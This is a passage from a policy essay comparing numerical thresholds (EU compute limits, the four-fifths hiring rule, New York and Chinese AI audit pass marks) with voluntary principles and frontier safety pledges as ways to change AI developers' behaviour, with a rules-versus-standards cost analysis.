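Evidence that developers respond to the 10^25 threshold would include notifications to the Commission and training runs deliberately kept below the threshold. It is unclear how many models providers have reported to the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but even a complete list would show only that companies accepted the classification, not that they trained their models differently.

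Training runs kept small to avoid the extra duties would be harder to detect, because a developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP for that reason would look just like one that ran out of money. DeepSeek-V3 was competitive with leading models at about a third of the threshold, but US limits on chip exports and the company's efficient design explain that better than EU law does. A researcher could check whether unusually many models fall just below the threshold, as economists do with incomes and tax thresholds. But with a few dozen large models, and outside estimates of training compute that can be wrong by a factor of two, only a very strong effect would be visible.

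Many developers have trained models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. A more capable model can be worth billions of dollars, so a leading developer is unlikely to train a weaker one to avoid the cost of writing risk reports.

The number still has an important effect because it identifies which companies must do the work in the Safety and Security chapter. Compute suits this purpose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before they build the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. A developer can therefore learn of its extra duties months before it has a model to test.

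### Why compute is a poor measure of risk

Training compute does not measure what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an already trained model, or spend more compute when the model answers questions. The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, which should catch some of the first three methods, but it does not count compute spent answering questions.

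Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model normally writes 500 tokens to answer a question. Its developer could let it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, and it might then solve much harder problems. Each answer would take about 100 times as much computing, but the training total would still be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to *Beyond Training*, neither the AI Act's threshold nor the former US one covered the computing a model uses to answer questions.

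A compute threshold can also miss specialized models. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, because Article 51 also allows a decision based on a model's capabilities or impact. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, addressed this problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold was 10^23 FLOP, which ESM3 exceeds, while the general one was 10^26.

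As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers the wrong models. The AI Act makes this worse by defining high-impact capabilities in relation to the most advanced models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 and may be far behind it by late 2026, but it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities until its provider rebuts the presumption.

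*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. The Commission can change the number, but the Act contains no formula that adjusts it automatically. Raising it would exempt older models such as Llama 3.1 405B, but also any new model that reached dangerous abilities with less compute.

### The four-fifths rule in hiring

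The four-fifths ratio comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, so it has had much longer to influence companies. Under the text codified by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" and generally don't treat a higher ratio as such evidence.

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a since-removed document on hiring software, gives an example in which 80 white applicants and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm. If 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants advance, the selection rates are 60 and 30 percent, and their ratio is 0.5, well below the 0.8 threshold.

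That result does not prove discrimination, but under the Guidelines the employer must then justify the test, usually with a study showing that it predicts job performance. Such studies are expensive, so employers have a strong reason to get above 0.8.

With small groups, even a fair tool will usually fail the four-fifths test. If it gives every applicant a 30 percent chance, and ten men and ten women apply, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about three times in four. With 1,000 applicants in each group, this would happen about once in 800 tries.

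A large group can also pass despite an obvious difference. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two hiring processes. If each had 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, the results would be:

| | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective process | 20 (2%) | 15 (1.5%) | 0.75 | Fails |
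| Less selective process | 900 (90%) | 730 (73%) | 0.81 | Passes |

The process that fails has a gap of five people, which could easily be chance, while the one that passes has a gap of 170, about ten times the standard error, which chance can't plausibly explain. Statisticians noticed the problem early. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* showed that the rule could lead to large errors, both finding an impact where none existed and missing a real one.

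The Guidelines allow for both errors. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. These exceptions make the rule more accurate but harder to put into software.

### How vendors built the ratio into software

Makers of hiring software did adjust their models in response to the four-fifths threshold. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often build a model and then compare selection rates between groups, using the four-fifths ratio or similar tests. If they find a significant difference, they remove the data that contributes to it, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Computer scientists have also developed methods that automate this by searching for the most accurate model whose ratio stays at or above 0.8.

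This is evidence that a threshold can change a product, and the change may help applicants. If a model gives points for playing lacrosse, and removing that detail doesn't make its predictions less accurate, women and minority applicants may gain and the employer loses nothing. The EEOC said in 2023 that developing an algorithm can produce several comparably effective versions, and that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory one.

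But a developer can also pass without making the software fairer. Most hiring tools give applicants a score, and the selection rates depend on where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply:

| Cutoff | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 50 | 42 | 0.84 |
| 80 points | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

A vendor could test the tool at a cutoff of 60 points and truthfully report that it passed. But an employer that interviews only applicants with 80 points would select twice as many men as women. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early screening step can pass while unequal rankings affect later decisions.

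They also doubt that companies always act in good faith. A vendor that passes the test it expects a court to use may prevent applicants from making even a preliminary case. It is unclear how many vendors rebuild their models mainly for this reason, or how often the rebuilt models treat applicants better. A useful study would compare the versions a vendor rejected with the one it sold, but vendors rarely publish the rejected versions.

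### What courts do with the ratio

The Supreme Court observed in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that the 0.8 threshold had provided no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", so vendors who treat it as the legal test are mistaken. According to Raghavan and Kim, a court may find disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even when the ratio is above 0.8, and may reject a claim when the ratio is lower.

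Judges more often ask whether chance could explain the difference. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test based on hair samples. Nearly all officers of every race passed, so the ratio was far above 0.8, but the appeals court still found that the officers had shown a statistically significant disparity. Other courts also want the difference to be large enough to matter in practice. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* describes a split between appeals courts over whether a small impact, such as one percent, can support a claim. An employer therefore can't assess its legal risk without knowing which court would hear the case.

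Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, blame computer scientists for treating one part of discrimination law as the whole. The field turned the ratio into a measure called "disparate impact" and built it into popular software for checking fairness. A developer of loan software can now calculate "disparate impact" with one command and get a number that looks like a legal conclusion, although the Guidelines cover only employment. A court's finding of disparate impact also depends on whether the employer can justify the practice and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, neither of which the software calculates.

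### The ratio's uncertain future

The Guidelines may soon disappear. The Justice Department concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026) that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The Office of Personnel Management has since removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations.

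The EEOC asked the White House to review its proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The rule would cover only the EEOC's interpretation, not other agencies' use of the Guidelines. Employers will need to check whether the final rule has been issued before relying on either the old text or its repeal.

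The Justice Department agrees with Raghavan and Kim that employers adjust their hiring methods to avoid legal trouble over unequal results. The department objects to such adjustments because it considers them discriminatory, while Raghavan and Kim object because companies can satisfy a statistical test without dealing with the underlying unfairness.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the June opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. The hiring-software company from the earlier examples could therefore still face a lawsuit over its ratio of 0.73. Openly tuning its software by race or sex would also be risky, because the Justice Department now regards that as intentional discrimination. Vendors may keep the ratio in their software for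 years after the rule of thumb is gone, since private plaintiffs could still sue their customers.

### New York City's ratio without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

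The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that selects applicants, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median. A company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Publication is supposed to put pressure on companies, since applicants, journalists and lawyers can read the result.

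This gives a company with a bad result a reason not to publish it. The law makes that fairly easy, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment. An employer can decide that its recruiters consider the score as one factor among several, and publish nothing.

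In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for the required postings. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report means that the employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool fell outside the definition. The figures date from the law's first months.

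Later evidence suggests that enforcement was weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's help line, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

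The penalties are small for a large employer. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of using a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation. Thirty days of use would bring at most $44,000 in fines for the missing audit. A discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio of 0.5 could cost much more, so an employer's lawyers might prefer risking the fines to publishing the ratio.

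The law may have led vendors to test and improve their tools before an auditor saw them. A count of postings would not detect that, so it cannot show that publishing ratios never works. Comparing the audits that vendors commissioned with those their customers published would show more, including whether the bad results were the ones left unpublished.

### China's pass rates

China has tied numerical test thresholds to permission to operate. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In February 2024, a technical committee published a document setting test thresholds for these assessments. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on November 1, 2025. The "T" in the standard's name marks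 it as voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to show officials that its service was ready.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
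| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

"Acceptable" has a specific political meaning here. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system. Other risks include discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A high score therefore does not show that a model is safe in the EU code's sense.

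To pass the two refusal tests with 300 questions in each sample, a model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A model that refused everything would fail the second test, so a developer cannot satisfy the standard by blocking every question about politics. An engineer can automate both tests and run them on every new version.

Developers responded because they could not legally launch without filing. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had listed 346 generative AI services that had completed it. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that companies were filtering sensitive material out of training data and building lists of forbidden keywords. These practices closely match the standard's tests. But Chinese internet companies had censored content for many years before the standard, so they would probably have filtered their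 models without it. The thresholds may have changed how companies tested their models more than whether they censored them.

Meeting the thresholds did not guarantee approval. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company consulted its peers, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Officials evidently had expectations beyond the published pass marks, and the company had to guess what some of them were.

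Companies could also exploit sampling. Suppose 89 percent of a model's answers are acceptable, just below the pass mark. The model would still pass a random test of 1,000 questions about one time in six. A company that drew five samples would have about a 60 percent chance of at least one pass, and could report that result. The company also writes the question bank, so it could choose easier questions. Both tricks are less useful when officials run the tests with questions the company has not seen.

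### Gaming, obsolescence and the number as the whole duty

Companies can game a number most easily when they control the measurement. A hiring vendor can choose the cutoff, and a New York employer can decide whether the law covers its tool. Training compute should be harder to misreport, because a large run uses a lot of hardware for a long time. A developer using 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If it reported only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a cloud bill for 60 days of training on those chips would show that the report was wrong. But officials have to obtain the bill, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing rules rely on figures companies report themselves.

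Numerical thresholds also become obsolete when products change. Raghavan and Kim point out that newer hiring tools may extract skills from a résumé or write a description of a candidate, without selecting anyone. A summary that describes men as "decisive" and women as "supportive" could influence every later interview, but it has no selection rate to compare with the four-fifths threshold. The agencies kept that threshold from 1978 until the EEOC moved to rescind the Guidelines, even after this software arrived. The European Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without replacing the whole Act.

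The third problem arises when a company stops its compliance work once it finds that its model is below the threshold. The provider of a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP still has the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53, and the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends against using training compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how many people use a model. A model below the threshold could have hundreds of millions of users.

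In hiring, the Guidelines do not apply to age or disability discrimination. Software could select 30 percent of applicants from every racial group and from each sex, for a perfect ratio of 1, while rejecting nearly everyone over 55. Separate laws protect those applicants, but a vendor that tested only the ratios in the Guidelines would not detect the problem.

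## Do broad principles and pledges change what developers do?

Governments have also asked AI companies for broad promises without numerical targets. In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set a penalty for breaking the commitments or a way to monitor them.

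*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies using what they had published about their work by the end of 2024. The researchers first had to decide what would count as keeping each promise.

### Turning a promise into a test

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks. The commitment sets no minimum for any of these, so a company with two overworked moderators could claim to have empowered its trust and safety team.

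Wang and colleagues turned this commitment into four yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and wrote criteria for each:

| Promise | What counted as keeping it | Companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Names a team and documents that it has adequate resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Advance AI safety research | Produces safety research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 of 16 |
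| Advance privacy | Reduces privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data | 10 of 16 |
| Protect children | Works with child-protection groups or acts against sexual abuse material; funding outside research is not enough | 11 of 16 |

Other researchers could reasonably have scored the companies differently. Wang and colleagues did not count Adobe's published research on fairness as safety research. They gave credit for a good step even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though it cannot detect the sexual exploitation of children in messages that its platforms encrypt end to end. In the end, the researchers questioned whether such high-level commitments are meaningful.

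The same procedure produced 30 indicators for the eight commitments, and so 480 scores for the 16 companies. Two researchers scored each one independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement rate is fairly low for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, would be about 0.5, compared with 0.93 for the researchers who sorted mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording, which would also affect engineers trying to carry them out.

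### How the companies scored

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple came last with four indicators (13 percent), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Some of the points were easy to earn. The average score for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies received the points automatically if their models produced neither. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand AI.

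The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The study's abstract reports an average score of 17 percent on this commitment, with 11 companies scoring zero, but its results section gives an average of 22.9 percent. The averages differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has full marks in the tables and zero in the text. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17 percent) without Palantir's three points and 11 of 48 (23 percent) with them.

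Both figures are low, but some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public. Others mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments precise, targeted and verifiable. A precise commitment states its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. A targeted one applies to particular companies or to one part of the industry, so that companies aren't asked to secure model weights they don't have. A government could make a commitment verifiable by asking for a public report six months later on what each company did. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each.

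Following this advice, the White House could have rewritten the promise on trust and safety teams so that a manager could act on it and a journalist could check it: "Each company that trains its own models will name the team that reviews releases, let that team delay a release, and publish within six months how many releases it reviewed and delayed."

### What would the companies have done anyway?

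The researchers based the 53 percent figure only on documents that the companies themselves had published, so it is not the share of promises they kept. A company that did good work in private would score badly, even though just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication.

A company could also score well without changing anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's business practices already fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. These gaps could easily reflect differences that existed before the companies signed. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the commitments changed the companies'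 behavior.

Comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign, before and after the pledge, would help show whether it changed what companies did. Suppose that two of the seven July signatories were already paying outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems before the pledge, and five were doing so a year later. Suppose also that the number rose from one to three among seven similar companies that had not signed. The signatories gained three and the others two, so the pledge might explain one company's change. With so few companies, that difference could also be chance, or the companies that signed may already have been planning to do more.

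Researchers could also compare activities within each company. If a signatory expanded the testing it had promised but not similar work it hadn't promised, the pledge would be a more plausible cause. Budgets and emails disclosed in lawsuits might show whether a manager approved a test because of the pledge.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Researchers can separate cause from coincidence more easily with individuals than with companies, because they can give a set of principles to some people and not to others. McNamara and colleagues did this in 2018 with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical problem at work. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers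 with those of a control group.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports "no evidence that the ACM code of ethics influences ethical decision-making".

The experiment could have missed a small effect. With two groups of 84, the shares choosing an answer in a single scenario would have to differ by about 15 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance, though combining the scenarios would reveal smaller differences. The decisions were also hypothetical. A developer who refuses a real order from her manager risks her job, and a code might matter more to her then because she could point to it.

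It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, notes that codes of ethics often lack actionable guidance. That might explain why the ACM code had no visible effect, but the study did not test that explanation.

The experiment is good evidence that pointing developers to a set of principles is not enough by itself to change what they do. It is weaker evidence about company pledges, because a company can back its pledge with staff, money and deadlines.

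### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) labels them "Guidance". The companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, according to the entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

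The companies also agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risks below those levels, they would not develop or deploy the model "at all" (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Each company chose its own thresholds.

The original 16 signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by February 10, 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Four more companies had joined by then. In March 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. These were 12 of the 20 signatories, including 10 of the original 16.

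The Midas Project (2025) judged the companies more strictly and found that most of the original 16 had not kept every part of the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among those that fell short, although both had published documents.

The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six companies had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories.

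Mistral and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu, still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they look to their government's standards instead. Mistral has signed the EU code, so if any of its models pose systemic risk, it may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework.

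### What graders found in the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere's lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also took the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and combined them into what they call a "peer ceiling":

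| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied its competitors' best practices would therefore score three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, which includes appointing an executive responsible for risk and having auditors check the work. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

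All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider". A reader of such a document could not predict what the company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have managed serious risks for decades. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal behind the criteria, so the group was not neutral about what a good framework contains. They graded what companies committed to on paper, which may differ from what the companies do.

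The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in June 2026. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai had not published a framework but still received a D-, partly because it had signed safety commitments and had a dedicated safety team.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

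The index also shows how a company can earn full marks on a vague pledge. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 100 percent for sharing information, partly because it had agreed to give a US government institute access to its models. But the 2026 index's section on reporting serious incidents and dangerous capabilities to governments records, based on OpenAI's survey answers, that the company had "no written requirement to notify any external body". These findings can both be true, because a company can have a way to share information with the government without a policy on when to use it. OpenAI is also legally required to report some incidents, regardless of its own policy.

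The overall scores show no clear trend. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64 out of a possible 4.3, OpenAI 2.10 and xAI 1.23. A year later they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 0.65. The institute changed some of its indicators and reviewers between the two editions, so only xAI's fall is large enough to be meaningful.

### The retreat from promises to pause

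The most demanding promise in the Seoul text was to stop if a model became too dangerous. The 2026 index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do.

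There is a reasonable argument for making a pause depend on competitors. A developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, who may be less careful, and the public faces much the same danger. But if two developers each promise to pause only when the other does, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. The index's reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a "race to the bottom".

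By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. According to the institute, neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it could end.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for competitors. But the companies set their own thresholds and can change them, and neither the British nor the South Korean government can penalize a company for breaking the commitments.

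Companies can also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but Stelling and colleagues point out that if a company doesn't publish its changes and its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens the framework.

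### The case for principles

Supporters of principles could answer that these studies test for the wrong effect. A broad principle may not change an engineer's decisions right away, but it can give an industry common terms, help employees argue for staff and time, and later provide wording for a law. It can do this before anyone knows what to measure. A government that tried to set numerical limits on dangerous capabilities in 2023 would have had few reliable tests to base them on.

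Safety frameworks are a good test of this argument because they began as voluntary practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul commitments, which drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The other nine companies published after the summit, most of them in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing is fairly strong evidence that the pledge led companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

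The frameworks also came to share a structure. METR found that they set out how a company will test its models for severe risks and then limit those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Legislators and regulators could build on that structure. Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter must now send the AI Office a framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The voluntary practice became a legal duty in less than two and a half years, between Anthropic's publication of its first policy in September 2023 and SB 53 taking effect in January 2026.

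But a law built on companies' own frameworks can inherit weaknesses such as vague wording. The voluntary frameworks may also have persuaded California legislators to accept a milder law, though nobody can observe what they would have passed without the frameworks.

There is less evidence that the frameworks gave safety staff more power. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its policy. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent on having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it.

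The best evidence that a framework affected a product comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had not confirmed that the model had reached its policy's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections the policy required above that threshold. Anthropic might have added similar safeguards without a policy. But the policy committed it in advance to a level of protection, and outsiders could compare the release with that commitment.

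## When do thresholds work better than principles?

Thresholds and principles have each changed some of what developers do, so a regulator has to choose between them for every duty it writes. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, treats the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to gather evidence and settle the details in advance. But a standard usually costs more to use, because each company has to work out what it requires, and a regulator or judge has to work it out again if there is a dispute.

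Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is set before or after people act, so a threshold is one kind of rule and a principle is a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow treats precision as a separate question. For example, a tax code can draw thousands of fine distinctions in advance, and a judge can decide a case afterwards with a one-line test.

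### The break-even point

On cost alone, a rule is worth writing when

number of applications × saving per application > extra drafting cost.

Suppose a threshold for testing hiring software would cost an agency $2 million more to draft than a general duty to "test adequately", but would save $5,000 in lawyers' fees and officials' time each time it was applied. The threshold would break even after being applied 400 times. It would save $3 million overall if applied 1,000 times, and lose $1.5 million if applied 100 times.

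An application here means any occasion when somebody has to work out what the duty requires. Most applications never reach a regulator. An engineer who checks a ratio and moves on has applied the rule, but a count of court cases would not include her check.

The agency pays for the drafting, but companies get much of the saving. If $3,000 of the $5,000 saved per application goes to companies and $2,000 to the agency, an agency considering only its own budget would want 1,000 applications before writing the threshold. Agencies may therefore write fewer thresholds than would be worthwhile overall.

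### Errors and stale numbers

This calculation assumes that both forms lead to equally good decisions. Suppose that in 3 percent of cases the threshold gives the wrong answer where people applying the principle would have got it right, and that each error costs $100,000 on average. The errors add $3,000 per application, so the saving falls to $2,000 and the break-even point rises to 1,000 applications. At 5 percent, the errors use up the whole saving and the threshold never breaks even, however often people apply it.

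Companies also make errors under principles. If they misjudge 4 percent of cases under the principle and 3 percent under the threshold, the threshold saves an extra $1,000 per application and breaks even at 334 applications. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which is a reason to expect fewer errors under thresholds in some fields. A small firm that can't afford a lawyer's opinion on "adequate" testing may test far too little or pay for unnecessary tests.

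An agency can reduce errors by letting companies contest the threshold's result, as the EU does with its compute threshold. Suppose one company in ten does so, each dispute costs $20,000, and the disputes eliminate all the errors, which cost $3,000 per application in the first example. The disputes cost an average of $2,000 per application, so the threshold now saves $3,000 per application and breaks even at 667 applications instead of 1,000.

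Numbers also go out of date. In this example, errors add nothing in the first year and another $2,000 per application in each year after that:

| Year | Net saving per application | With 200 applications a year | With 400 applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 | $3,000 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 3 | $1,000 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 4 | –$1,000 | –$0.2 million | –$0.4 million |

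The agency should revise or repeal the threshold at the end of its third year. With 200 applications a year, companies would have applied it 600 times by then, more than the original break-even point of 400, but the $1.8 million saved would not cover the cost of drafting it. With 400 applications a year, the savings would exceed the drafting cost by $1.6 million.

Because AI changes quickly, numerical thresholds usually go out of date sooner, but some last longer than others. A compute threshold depends on how efficiently developers can train models, which changes every year. A five-day deadline for reporting a security breach will probably still make sense after several generations of models, because it depends on how fast people can write a report. Thresholds for deadlines, record-keeping and staffing are therefore safer to set early than thresholds for what a model can do.

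Some questions also come up more often than others. Thousands of employers screen applicants and face much the same question about bias each time. Only a few companies ever have to decide whether a new model is too dangerous to release, and each model raises somewhat different questions. Kaplow's argument supports a threshold for bias in hiring and a principle for model releases.

This cost comparison is no longer useful if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose that, under a principle, one release in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage that a fixed limit would have prevented. The expected cost is $1 million per release, so the $5,000 saving and even the $2 million drafting cost are minor by comparison. The choice then depends almost entirely on which form prevents more disasters. We can't determine that from drafting costs, and there have been too few disasters to compare the two forms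 by counting them.

### Experiments on financial officers

Accountants have argued for decades about whether standards should set detailed rules or broad principles. American standards consist mostly of detailed rules, while the international standards that many other countries follow rely more on principles. Supporters of rules expect precise limits to leave managers less room to make their company's finances look better than they are, while supporters of principles expect managers to arrange their business to fall on whichever side of a limit suits them.

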